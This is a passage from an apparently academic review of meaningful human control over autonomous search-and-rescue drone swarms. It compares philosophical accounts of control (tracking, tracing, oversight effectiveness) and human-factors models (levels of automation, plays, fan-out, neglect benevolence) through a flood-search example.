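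Tracking means that the system responds to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts. For the facts, the two philosophers borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let $P$ be the statement "there is a person on this roof". The system tracks $P$ if:

1. were $P$ false, the system would not report a person;
2. were $P$ true, it would.

They do not demand perfection, and they accept that someone must set a reasonable threshold for reliability. In engineering terms, the test loosely resembles a requirement for few false alarms and high sensitivity. But sensitivity is an average over many people, while Nozick's test concerns one particular man, in the coat he is wearing and the light at that moment. A detector with 90% sensitivity might find every walking adult in a bright jacket and hardly anyone sitting still in brown clothes.

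Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It classified new photographs correctly, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures contained. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Good results on a test set therefore do not prove that a system responds to the right thing.

Tracking reasons means that the system's behaviour changes when people's reasons change. If the supervisor hears that the care home is empty and removes the weight given to it, the drones should go elsewhere. The system can also track other people's reasons. Drones that follow a rule to stay out of a rescue helicopter's path are tracking the reasons of whoever wrote the rule, even when the supervisor would like an exception. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can be under meaningful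 human control and still serve bad ends.

Tracing means that the outcome leads back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who properly understands it and what it may do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain the idea with a drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink. With machines, someone else may have made the earlier choice. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system should have checked beforehand that it would let him do his duty. If he did, and the design was at fault, responsibility moves to the designers. In the flood example, the error of missing the man might trace back to an officer who chose the score threshold months earlier.

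### Requirements for designers and supervisors

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns tracking and tracing into four properties of a system, because the two concepts alone do not specify what an engineer should build.

- **An explicit moral operating domain.** Designers state where the system can work and where it ought to. Darkness is outside what the flood drones' cameras can handle. Filming through bedroom windows is well within their abilities, but they ought not to do it.
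- **Compatible representations.** People and software need pictures of the task that fit together. When no marker appears, the software has recorded only that no patch scored above the threshold. If the supervisor takes this to mean that the street is empty, the two pictures do not fit.
- **Matched ability, authority and responsibility.** People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over.
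- **Links in both directions.** People who make a morally important choice should know at the time that they are making one. Afterwards, an investigator should be able to find the human decisions behind any outcome.

The third property amounts to an ordering:

$$\text{ability} \ge \text{authority} \ge \text{responsibility}$$

The supervisor has the authority to declare the garage street searched, but little ability to tell whether it is empty. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that people with final authority cannot act responsibly if they lack the ability to use it. They also admit that their links require more than the original tracing condition, because a service has to log who set the threshold and why. They concede that moral limits will stay blurred, so people must remain free to decide that a system should not operate in some places at all.

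Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the person who supervises. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they hold that a supervisor is effective only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what her own interventions would achieve.
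- **Self-control.** She can decide on a course of action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep her attention on the job.
- **Fitting intentions.** She actually wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues hold that oversight is effective when the supervisor has causal power, epistemic access to the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three together make her morally responsible, so the paper sums up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. "Pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, do not count as causal power. A "redirect" button for a drone becomes a pseudo-option whenever the drone is out of radio contact. A supervisor can lose self-control through no fault of her own if the work is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

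*Don't blame me* (2026) offers a little evidence about causal power. In a study involving a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. A supervisor who feels less connected may stop looking for ways to intervene, though the feeling does not make them less responsible. Designers have the least influence over intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers cannot stop someone with bad intentions from overseeing badly, though satisfying work may make good intentions more likely.

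### The supervisor set the map but chose no position

On almost every account, a supervisor can keep meaningful control over drones that analyse sensor data and choose their own positions. Longo explicitly says that such control does not require a person to direct every drone movement. People need control over the mission's purpose and boundaries, morally important classifications, and the arrangements for intervention and review. Drones can navigate and search on their own within those limits.

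Tracking gives a more precise reason. If the supervisor had marked a different street as urgent, the drones would have gone there, so their positions depend on her reasons even though she chose none of the coordinates. This can fail, as it did when the tarpaulin on the 10 km road was misidentified as a person and both drones moved, although the supervisor's priorities had not changed. Where drones settle can also depend on where they started, which does not reflect anyone's reasons.

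The operator also needs to foresee roughly how the weights she sets will affect the drones, including when a change would break the radio link. If she can't, then in Sterz and colleagues' terms she has causal power without epistemic access. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, suggests letting operators simulate a command before they send it. In the flood case, previewing where the drones would settle and which links they would lose would solve much of this problem.

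Whether control is meaningful also depends on who wrote the options. Verbruggen reports a comparison of two American air-defence systems, Aegis and Patriot. Commanders on Aegis ships write their own rules for each mission, whereas Patriot operators choose from preset modes. Aegis therefore comes closer to carrying out the commander's intent, and Patriot to carrying out the designers' intent. A supervisor who paints the map herself is like an Aegis commander. If she could only pick "flood" or "forest" from a menu, the drones' positions would mostly reflect the reasons of whoever wrote the menu.

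In a 2019 analysis of military targeting, Ekelhof suggests that looking for one person in control of everything is a mistake. Longo reports Ekelhof's view that people already share the work across a cycle from finding a target to assessing the damage, and that nobody has full control at any stage, even when the weapons are not autonomous. Horowitz and Scharre describe the same division in a planned air strike, where lawyers, staff and commanders decide on the target and a pilot carries out the mission.

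Control in a flood search is similarly divided among the officers who bought and configured the drones, the supervisor and the boat crews. Each may assume that someone else checked the detector. Longo therefore wants organisations to write down what each role is responsible for.

### The drone discarded the decisive picture

The accounts differ more over the missed man. Sterz and colleagues do not require perfect knowledge, so the supervisor could have been effective without seeing him. If she had known that the detector rarely picks out people who sit still, and had a boat to spare, she could have sent a crew to check the roofs. She needed to know about this weakness in the detector, but her map was clean and had no warning about it.

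Horowitz and Scharre would look at the testing and training done before take-off. They count trained people as in control of missiles that nobody can recall, because those people understand how the missiles behave and what their limits are. By the same reasoning, the supervisor would still be in control if the detector occasionally missed someone, provided the fire service had tested it on motionless people in floods and taught her the results. If it had been tested only on clear photographs of actors, her decision would not have been informed.

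The system failed to track the fact that mattered most. One miss does not necessarily violate the tracking condition, which allows for some error. But if the flood detector is as poor at detecting motionless people as the ones Venkat and Anjali tested, it does not track people like him at all, whatever its average sensitivity.

Suppose the developer knew about this weakness, a planner at the fire service accepted it to save bandwidth, and neither told the supervisor. The tracing condition is met because at least one person in the chain understood the system. But Sterz and colleagues would call the supervisor's oversight ineffective, and Horowitz and Scharre would consider her training inadequate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would say her responsibility exceeded her ability, although an investigator using their log would find the planner.

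A different supervisor might know all about the detector but close streets early to get a good completion time. Only Sterz and colleagues make good intentions a condition, so her motive by itself makes the control defective only on their account.

The table shows what each account probably implies for the two cases. These are inferences from the texts, which were mostly written with weapons, cars or office software in mind.

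| Account | She set the map but chose no position | The drone discarded the decisive picture |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | In control, but less so over a larger area or a longer time | Not in control, unless she had accurate information about the detector's limits |
| Horowitz and Scharre | In control, if she has the training to foresee the effects | In control only if realistic tests had shown the limits and she knew them |
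| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | In control, while positions follow human reasons and real facts | Tracking fails if the system routinely misses such people, even if tracing succeeds |
| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | In control, if she and the software interpret the map alike | Not in control, because her responsibility exceeds her ability |
| Sterz and colleagues | Effective, if she can foresee the results and redirect a drone | Ineffective, unless she knew of the weakness and could act on it |
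| Ekelhof | Control is shared, and the map is her part of it | Look to whoever chose and configured the detector |
| US standard | Probably appropriate | Depends on testing and training |

The accounts differ over who was in control, but they suggest much the same fix. Tracking applies to the whole system, including its people, so a boat crew that checked the roofs could make up for a weak detector. If the supervisor knew that people sitting still might be missing from the map, she would have a reason to send a crew even when the map was empty.

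### Is the term too vague to apply?

Critics have complained about the word "meaningful" from the start. Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase, or lead to bad policy by making a problem look solved. Verbruggen found that writers use the phrase for different things, including a legal device for keeping people responsible and a design principle.

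Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" are just as vague as "meaningful" until somebody says what kind of control is necessary, and that the phrase "meaningful human control" was meant to start that discussion. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers the American wording, but a weaker one for someone who has to write a rule.

In *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, Musco Eklund (2020) compared how states and campaign groups defined meaningful human control. She found that several elements recurred: understanding the weapon and its surroundings, predictability, supervision and accountability. But the parties disagreed about specific questions, such as whether an operator must always be able to cancel an operation. She concluded that the concept was not yet defined well enough to be the basis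 of regulation, though its elements were a useful starting point.

The concept is less vague when applied to one decision at a time. It is hard to say whether a search is under meaningful human control, but easier to assess whether the supervisor knows enough to call a street searched, because that depends on the detector's sensitivity, the light and the number of passes. None of these accounts specifies how much is enough. A sensitivity of 90% might be acceptable for a first sweep but far too low for deciding to stop looking, so someone in the fire service has to set the figure.

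### When a human check lends cover to a bad system

Green, who analysed 41 policy documents on the use of algorithms, makes a more damaging objection. As Sterz and colleagues summarise his critique and related work, rules that require human oversight assume an ability that people may lack. Automation bias and algorithm aversion both impair it. Training and confidence scores help in some studies and not in others. Requiring human oversight is also slightly absurd, because organisations often adopt algorithms to avoid human mistakes and then ask humans to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

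The check can also make a poor system look acceptable. Longo cites Green's further concern that requiring a human in the loop encourages rubber-stamping and shifts responsibility from designers and institutions to front-line staff. A fire service might answer doubts about its detector by saying that a trained officer reviews every alert. That would be true, but the review would not help the man on the garage roof, because he never triggered an alert.

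Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. Operators have caught a machine's errors in some cases, and research has identified some designs that help. In one of these, the software offers a set of possible answers, built so that the right one is in the set with at least a chosen probability. If the set contains one answer, the software acts on it; if it contains several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people and software together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the set. A design like this could help the supervisor with doubtful markers, but not with a picture that the drone did not send.

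The reply does not rebut Green's main demand for evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so. If anything, testers can use the four conditions to decide what to look for. A service could measure whether supervisors know which streets the detector has covered badly, and whether they can redirect a drone in time.

Kahn also thinks that a human in the loop gives a false sense of security, but she wants armed forces to adopt the technology and manage overreliance through testing, training and doctrine. She argues that requiring human control has never been standard practice when people delegate tasks to machines, and that it can overload operators who are already under stress. Both critics ask for evidence and preparation, and disagree mainly about how suspicious to be of the technology in the meantime.

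### Can anyone control a swarm as a whole?

The accounts so far assume that there is something for the supervisor to control. Verbruggen, writing for a network of European think tanks, the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, questions this for swarms. She describes four ways to steer one:

- switch between prepared sets of behaviour, or "playbooks"
- change a setting, such as the minimum distance between drones
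- steer one drone and let its neighbours respond
- alter the drones' virtual surroundings with markers that attract or repel them

The importance map is closest to the last of the four, all of which rely largely on indirect effects. Verbruggen argues that an operator cannot command the swarm as such, because physically only individual drones exist. The operator changes how the drones act or what they respond to, which in turn changes the group's behaviour.

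A drone swarm's behaviour can be hard to predict, and verifying that each drone meets its specification does not verify how the group will behave. If a swarm has partly broken up, repeated orders to regroup may scatter it further. The operator sometimes does better to wait, though few people under pressure would guess this.

An operator can control a group of drones indirectly, just as a driver controls a car without commanding each piston. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that a system can be under meaningful control however many layers of software lie between a person and the result. Such control depends on whether the group responds to the operator's reasons in a way that she can foresee. Some groups do respond this way. For example, anyone who knows the coverage rule can work out where two drones will settle on a road.

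Verbruggen sees the worst problems in decentralised swarms, especially those whose group behaviour nobody programmed directly. In 2019 she thought operational military swarms were decades away, and she drew on research done mostly in simulations and laboratories. Her objection is much weaker for four drones that follow a known rule, although their route still depends partly on what they detect along the way.

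Verbruggen's practical conclusion conflicts with that of Horowitz and Scharre, who do not require that people be able to call off a weapon after launch. She argues that people need some control over a swarm while it operates, because it can do far more after launch than a munition can and its members keep responding to one another. She is surely right about the flood search, where drone 2 may choose a new street every few minutes. A supervisor who could not intervene after take-off would have approved many choices without being able to imagine them.

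### What operators can see, contest and override

Longo's November 2026 argument focuses on the conditions in which the operator works rather than on the operator. Control is meaningful, on this view, when operators can see what matters, including how uncertain it is, when they can contest and override what the system does, and when their organisation judges their decisions fairly afterwards. Overriding changes one result, as when the supervisor redirects drone 2, while contesting challenges what produced the result. For example, if boat crews kept finding people on roofs that the drones had passed over, they should be able to get the threshold changed or the detector withdrawn. Longo would extend the right to contest to the people the system classifies.

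Longo also criticises Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, among others, for tying responsibility to an ideal person who always intervenes with full awareness. This criticism applies more to the demand for "full" awareness than to their theory, which allows responsibility to lie with somebody who made a decision long before the event. Longo disagrees with them less than the criticism suggests, and goes on to use their conditions of tracking and tracing to explain what control requires.

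The main illustration is remote triage, which means deciding from a distance whom to help first when there is not enough help for everyone. A drone estimates casualties' vital signs, and a screen shows the operator a category and a confidence score for each person. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone can all distort the measurements. In one study that Longo cites, heart-rate estimates from a drone had an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute, and a third of the recordings gave no usable result. A single score hides such differences in reliability, so the operator has to decide whether to approve a category without seeing much of the uncertainty behind it.

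The organisation then builds its procedures around the screen. Its log records that she approved a category, but not how uncertain the category was or what she could have known. If the casualty dies after receiving a low priority, the record makes her appear responsible. Longo uses the established term "moral crumple zone" for when the person nearest the machine takes the blame for failures elsewhere, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

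Public expectations may also change. If officials get used to treating the people on the screen as everyone in need, they will leave people under debris or indoors out of their account of the disaster. After the flood, an accurate report that crews had reached everyone the drones detected could still omit the man on the garage roof.

Longo argues that screens, logs and public reports all need to change together. Screens would show doubtful readings and hidden areas, logs would preserve the reasons available at the time, and public reports would state what the system could not detect. Showing uncertainty on a screen achieves little if the log records only approvals, and even a better log is of little use if public reports equate detection with need. Some designs already reserve a judgement for people. The Aerial Remote Triage System, for example, has a violet category for cases in which it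 would be unethical to declare someone dead from a distance.

Longo chose the studies in this narrative review for their relevance rather than through a systematic search, so contrary evidence may be missing. The triage case combines findings from separate studies into a plausible sequence and is not a record of one disaster. Most of the experiments used prototypes, often with healthy volunteers and simulated injuries. For these reasons, Longo calls the design recommendations working hypotheses. A fire service could test the first one fairly cheaply by showing supervisors the same casualties with and without the uncertainty and counting how many wrong triage categories they approve.

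## Models of how people and drones divide the work

A fire service that wants its supervisor to have meaningful control must decide which jobs the software does, when it has to wait for her, and how many drones one person can look after. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have models for all of these decisions. Most of the models are older than drones that filter their own pictures and don't fit them well.

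### Four stages instead of one level

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At level 1 a person does everything, at level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, at level 6 it gives a person limited time to veto an action, and at level 10 it ignores people. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting.

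Onboard analysis mostly automates the analysing stage. Self-positioning automates the choosing and acting stages, because the software selects a viewpoint and flies the drone there. This positioning also affects what data the drone gathers next.

Suppose the fire service could buy either of two simpler systems.

| Stage | Drone that filters its pictures but does not steer itself | Drone that steers itself but sends all its video |
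|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Supervisor points the camera | Software points the camera |
| Analysing it | Software, which discards most pictures | Supervisor, who watches the video |
| Choosing where to fly | Supervisor | Software |
| Flying there | Supervisor | Software |

A single "level of autonomy" hides the difference between a drone that steers itself and one that filters its own pictures. The self-steering drone gives the supervisor at least a chance of noticing the man on the garage roof, while the filtering drone may discard every picture of him even as she flies it by hand. Most people would still probably call the self-steering drone the more autonomous of the two. The flood drones do both, yet a rating based on the final decision would class the whole search as lightly automated, because a person approves every boat that is sent.

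*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) draws a related distinction between "automation", which is what a swarm is able to do, and "autonomy", which is the freedom people give it. If people give the swarm too little freedom, they waste its abilities, and if they give it too much, they may rely on abilities it lacks. For example, the flood detector can hardly find anyone at dusk, but it is still free to discard any picture. In terms of the four stages, the supervisor has then lost control of the analysis, even if she can still redirect every drone.

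Parasuraman and colleagues predict that automation changes people's work instead of just removing some of it, so a designer should expect different effects on workload, awareness and skill at each of the model's four stages. Such predictions have an unimpressive record. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. The stages are still a good checklist for identifying which work the software has taken over, but they are a poor basis for predicting how well a particular supervisor will cope.

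### Approval before action, veto during it

The fifth step of the old scale keeps a human in the loop, which researchers also call management by consent. The sixth step puts a human on the loop, which they also call management by exception.

If each of the three search drones finishes a street every three minutes, and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to check a proposed next street against her map, then requiring her approval makes each drone hover for at least 20 seconds after every street. This wastes at least 10% of its flying time. A waiting drone hovers until she decides or its battery runs out, so if she spends two minutes on the radio to a boat crew, it hovers for those two minutes.

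Now give her a 30-second window for a veto instead. The drones can set off while the window is open, so they lose no time, and she has 10 seconds to spare. But if two drones finish together, she won't have checked the second plan until 40 seconds have passed, which is 10 seconds too late. Three at once would need a full minute. In general, the window has to be at least as long as

$$n \times t + 2d$$

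where $n$ is the number of plans that arrive together, $t$ is the time she needs for each, and $d$ is the radio delay in each direction. With a delay of 10 seconds each way, a 30-second window leaves her 10 seconds, half of what she needs for a single plan.

Under management by consent, a drone waits for the operator's approval before it acts, while under management by exception it goes ahead unless she objects. *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen, 2021) cites earlier findings that operators perform better under exception. Exception seems a sensible default for choosing the next street to search, because the operator can always send the drone back. It would be a bad default for declaring a street searched, since nobody is likely to go back and check.

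A drone can also combine the two. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) represents such arrangements as strings of letters. U means the user keeps the decision indefinitely, A means the machine makes it, and D means a change of plan that allows more time to decide. In the flood, drone 2 might ask the supervisor, slow down if she does not answer, ask again, and choose for itself if she still does not answer. The right order depends on how likely she is to answer and how fast the harm from waiting grows.

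A supervisor has lost control under management by consent if she approves plans faster than she can read them, and under management by exception if the time to veto a plan runs out before she has looked at it. A service could measure both from its logs. Neither arrangement can cover the pictures that the filter discards, because the filter would save her no work if she had to review each one.

### Calling a play

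A supervisor who approves streets one at a time still has to manage individual drones. Delegation by plays is named after the plays in team sports, where a captain calls a move and each player already knows their part. The supervisor might pick "search behind the blocks and keep the link" and mark an area on her map. The software then works out which drone acts as the relay, how far apart the others should be, and what route each will fly. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used plays in trials with large swarms.

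Plays reduce what *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) calls command complexity, the number of decisions and actions a task demands of the operator. When robots work independently of each other, her effort grows in proportion to their number. If she gives one order per drone and each order takes 15 seconds, four drones take a minute and 40 take ten minutes. A play that takes her 30 seconds to choose and place takes 30 seconds whether it directs four drones or 40.

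In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people influenced a swarm through a helper robot, much as a shepherd uses a dog. They reported less workload when they could choose from ready-made movements than when they steered directly, but they also suggested letting users override those movements with direct steering. The study recommends adjustable settings, such as the radius of the arc that the helper follows.

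A play leaves some decisions to the software. In the flood, the quickest way to keep the link behind the blocks might be to take drone 1 away from the care home and use it as a second relay. The software would have done what the supervisor asked, but she had assumed that the care home came first. She could add a rule that drone 1 must stay there, and another for the bungalows, but each rule takes time. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) describes this trade-off, in which some operators constrain the automation heavily and lose time, while others constrain it lightly and risk behaviour they did not intend.

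An operator can lose control of a play even if every drone follows it, because the software may fill gaps in the play in ways the operator would have refused, and the operator may not find out in time. The operator can also lose control when nobody has written a suitable play, and then needs a way to command individual drones.

### Steering a leader or painting a map

Saffre and colleagues sort ways of controlling a swarm into direct and indirect methods. In their direct method, a person pilots one drone and the rest arrange themselves around it. In their simulation of 37 drones, the operator could also set the whole group's target speed, acceleration and separation.

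Each of the other 36 drones responds only to the leader and its two nearest neighbours. It moves towards any of these that is further away than the target separation and away from any that is closer. With high acceleration and low speed, the drones settle into a regular hexagonal grid, which suits a systematic survey. With high speed and low acceleration, they fly around the leader in paths that are hard to predict. The operator uses sliders to switch between these behaviours and does not plan a route for any drone.

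The sliders do not always work as a person would expect. For example, two drones hover 100 m apart, with a target separation of 50 m and a top speed of 10 m/s. They fly towards each other, start braking when they are 50 m apart, and overshoot. If they accelerate and brake at 10 m/s², the gap then swings between 40 and 60 m. Halving that rate widens the swing to between 30 and 70 m, because the drones take longer to stop. A designer could correct this for two drones by making them brake earlier. For dozens of drones that all affect one another's movements, Saffre and colleagues consider the calculation almost impossible, so, like Verbruggen, they want operators to be able to simulate a change before making it.

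Their indirect method is for patrols that last longer than a drone's battery. The operator paints an area on a map, and the software keeps a heat map of the places that no drone has visited lately. A virtual signal builds up and spreads wherever no drone is present, and a visit clears it. A drone leaving its base flies toward the place where the signal is strongest. The operator can erase part of the area, extend it, or add a large amount of the signal, called a "honeypot", to draw drones to one place.

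The importance map in the flood is also a form of indirect control, and its weakness is that the supervisor can lose track of what the drones are doing. Saffre and colleagues think direct control probably keeps an operator better informed from moment to moment. They recommend it for short, tactical tasks and indirect control for longer ones, but consider the handover between the two an unsolved problem. If the supervisor suddenly takes control of drone 2, she has to find out its height, its battery level and what is in front of it, while the other three fly unsupervised.

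Stronger operator control can make a swarm perform worse. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated robots that search for a good site as honeybees do, by exploring, returning to a hub and recruiting others. An operator could place beacons to attract them. Weak beacons affected only robots that were already exploring nearby, while strong ones also drew robots out from the hub and made them ignore every other site. When traps that the operator did not know about surrounded the best site, the swarm lost at least 80% of its robots with strong beacons and no more than 21% with weak ones. In another test, the simulated operator had false information and persistently promoted one site. Strong beacons let the operator impose any site, but with weak ones the swarm was more often able to choose the best.

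The programmed operator always ignored the robots' information, so the test shows the worst that strong influence can do. It still exposes a problem with equating control and obedience, because with strong beacons the swarm followed the operator's wishes almost perfectly but failed to track the facts. A supervisor in the flood who gives one street an enormous weight because of a mistaken phone call could likewise prevent the drones from finding people elsewhere. With direct control, she has lost control when the group no longer follows the leader or the settings as she expects. With indirect control, the warning sign is that she can't explain the drones' positions from her own map.

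### When either side can change the arrangement

A fixed division of work will sometimes be wrong because the supervisor may be idle at one time and overloaded at another. Hussein and Abbass distinguish three remedies by who changes the division. In adaptable systems the supervisor does, which gives her one more job when she is busiest. In adaptive systems the software does, so no human makes that decision about authority. In mixed-initiative systems the supervisor and the software share the decision. For example, the software might take over only when there is no time to ask her, and otherwise leave the choice to her.

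There is some reason to involve both people and drones. Hussein and Abbass cite simulated foraging missions in which even simple swarms did better on their own than when people controlled their low-level actions, although the people adapted better to unstructured surroundings.

Self-adapting software ordinarily repeats a cycle of monitoring, analysing, planning and acting. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) adds the human operator to every step and applies this model to DroneResponse, a drone system. The system therefore also collects data about the operator's goals, workload and response times. A drone requests help when its confidence is low. If the operator's answers start to slow down, the software can change the type and frequency of its alerts. The operator can also change the plan or take over a task.

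A person and a machine can end up carrying out competing plans, which Cleland-Huang and colleagues call a tug-of-war. Their example is the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. Software on both aircraft wrongly calculated that the nose was too high and kept pushing it down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The system was not designed to detect the conflict.

A milder version of this problem occurs in the flood example. The supervisor calls drone 2 back from the tarpaulin, but the software sends it out again because the false detection is still on the importance map. She may repeat the order several times before she realises why. An override should therefore also remove the weight that caused the move, or keep the drone under her command until she releases it. If her orders last only until the software next updates its plan, she has lost control even if the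 drone obeys every order.

### Software that watches the supervisor

Some adaptive systems also estimate the operator's mental state. Longo describes designs that monitor her brain activity, heart rate, breathing and eye movements for signs of overload or tiredness, then shift tasks between her and the swarm. STEADFAST, the Dutch research project behind Longo's report, is exploring this for military and rescue teams. The aim is reasonable because both too much work and too little can harm performance.

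It is hard to know when to shift. Hussein and colleagues cite research in which the right workload threshold depended on both the person and the task. A higher threshold meant more work for people. It also improved their awareness on some tasks but brought no benefit on others. A fast pulse is also ambiguous. The supervisor's pulse might rise because she has just seen a child in a thumbnail and is about to redirect drone 3. Software that treats this as overload might take over the routing just when she has a good reason to intervene.

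Longo raises four objections:

- **Surveillance.** An employer may later use data collected to prevent fatigue for ranking or disciplining staff, and it is hard for employees to refuse consent freely.
- **Opacity.** The software learns more and more about the operator, while she may not know why it changed the division of work or which signal prompted it.
- **Loss of skill.** If the software takes over the hard cases, she gets no practice at them, though she remains responsible for decisions she has hardly been making.
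- **Misreading.** Models trained on neurotypical people may mistake another person's normal patterns of attention or stress for a problem, and then reduce her authority or question her fitness for the job.

The surveillance objection is a prediction, not a finding about drone operators, and clear rules on data could reduce the problem considerably. Opacity affects control more directly. Longo wants operators to be able to see when and why the division of work shifts, and to contest or reverse the change. Otherwise, a supervisor could lose authority over a decision without knowing it. Loss of skill is harder to fix because it builds up over months, even though each handover may have been justified. A fire service could reserve some difficult cases for people during exercises, even when the software would be quicker.

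### How many drones one person can supervise

Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long each intervention takes:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

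Suppose a drone can manage alone for four minutes and each intervention takes 30 seconds. While one drone works alone, the supervisor has time to attend to 240 / 30 = 8 others. Adding the drone she has just left gives an estimate of nine drones.

*FleetScape* applies the idea to data from preliminary studies. Each drone needed an interaction about every 263 seconds, and a manual takeover took about 38 seconds, including five for the pilot to grasp the situation. If every interaction were a takeover, one pilot could manage about seven drones (263 divided by 38). There is no "plus one" because the calculation uses the whole interval between interactions. The researchers averaged the time for takeovers with the times for take-offs and route changes, and went on to test fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

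Experiments with other robots have produced similar numbers. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in simulated searches run by Olsen and Wood, adding robots beyond about eight brought little benefit, though the limit probably depends heavily on the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* gives a range of eight to twelve from earlier work. These figures are for robots that need attention one at a time, so they don't limit how many a single play or map can direct.

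The formula assumes that the drones take turns. With four drones in the worked example, the supervisor is busy for 120 of every 270 seconds, or 44% of the time. But if the relay moves, the light fails or the wind rises, all four can need her at once. She then reaches the last drone after 90 seconds and finishes with it after two minutes. If a drone can wait only a minute before it starts its fallback, she can deal with two of the four. With all nine drones, the last one waits four minutes. These surges would barely change her average workload over the afternoon.

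Drones in one fleet share the same weather, relay and software, so several can be expected to need an operator's help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots learning to handle objects, estimates that ten robots would occupy one operator for between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. It proposes pausing only the robot that needs help while the others carry on. Unlike a robot at a workbench, a hovering drone cannot wait indefinitely, because it is using up its battery.

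Several other things push the real number below the estimate:

- Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that the formula ignores false alarms. If each drone in the worked example also sent a false marker every 90 seconds, and each took ten seconds to dismiss, a drone would need a minute of attention in every 270 seconds instead of half a minute. The limit would fall from nine drones to four.
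- Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, add the time that vehicles spend waiting for the operator. Even under management by exception, the time she needed to regain awareness of the situation cut her capacity by 36%. A cut of that size would reduce nine drones to fewer than six.
- A drone may go four minutes without attention because it works well alone, or merely because the operator is busy elsewhere. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) blames this mixing of robot ability and human behaviour for predictions that are too optimistic.
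- Fleets change size as drones land to recharge. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), people's workload stayed high while a swarm slowly shrank, although their performance hardly suffered.

According to the formula, a supervisor loses control when the drones need more attention than she has time to give. But she can lose control much earlier if several drones need attention at once and the last in the queue has to wait longer than it safely can. A fire service would do better to base its fleet size on that safe waiting time than on the average demand for attention.

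Fan-out is also misleadingly high for a drone that fails silently, because a drone that sends no markers seems to need very little attention. If the service estimates neglect time from how often drones send requests for help, its worst detector will appear to let one person supervise the most drones.

### When quick intervention does harm

Neglect time assumes that a robot does worse the longer people ignore it. But a swarm may do better if people leave it alone for a while after a command, as Verbruggen warned. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014), Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues formally defined this effect. They proved that it occurs in a class of linear systems, in which effects add up in proportion to their causes, and showed how to calculate the best time for the next command.

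Suppose a supervisor orders four drones to fly north, but their compasses are wrong, so two head 40° and 10° to one side of north and the other two head 20° and 30° to the other side. Each drone then turns to the group's average heading. The errors cancel out (40 + 10 − 20 − 30 = 0), and all four fly north. If the supervisor sees them scattering and repeats the order before they have averaged their headings, each goes back to following its own faulty compass and they scatter again.

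In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) tested a system of this kind with 21 people and 40 simulated ground robots. The robots had to stay close together because a target counted as found only if at least six of them detected it at once. In one condition, commands and pictures each arrived ten seconds late, and people gave about 18 heading commands per mission instead of 28. The swarm also stayed better connected.

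People working with the delay also found fewer targets, an average of 16.7 compared with 19.9 without it. When the screen predicted where the robots would be, people found 18.9, and the swarm was still better connected than without the delay. Waiting longer between commands evidently helped to hold the swarm together, but was not enough by itself to help people find more targets. Frequent commands also helped, because they gave people finer control over where the swarm went.

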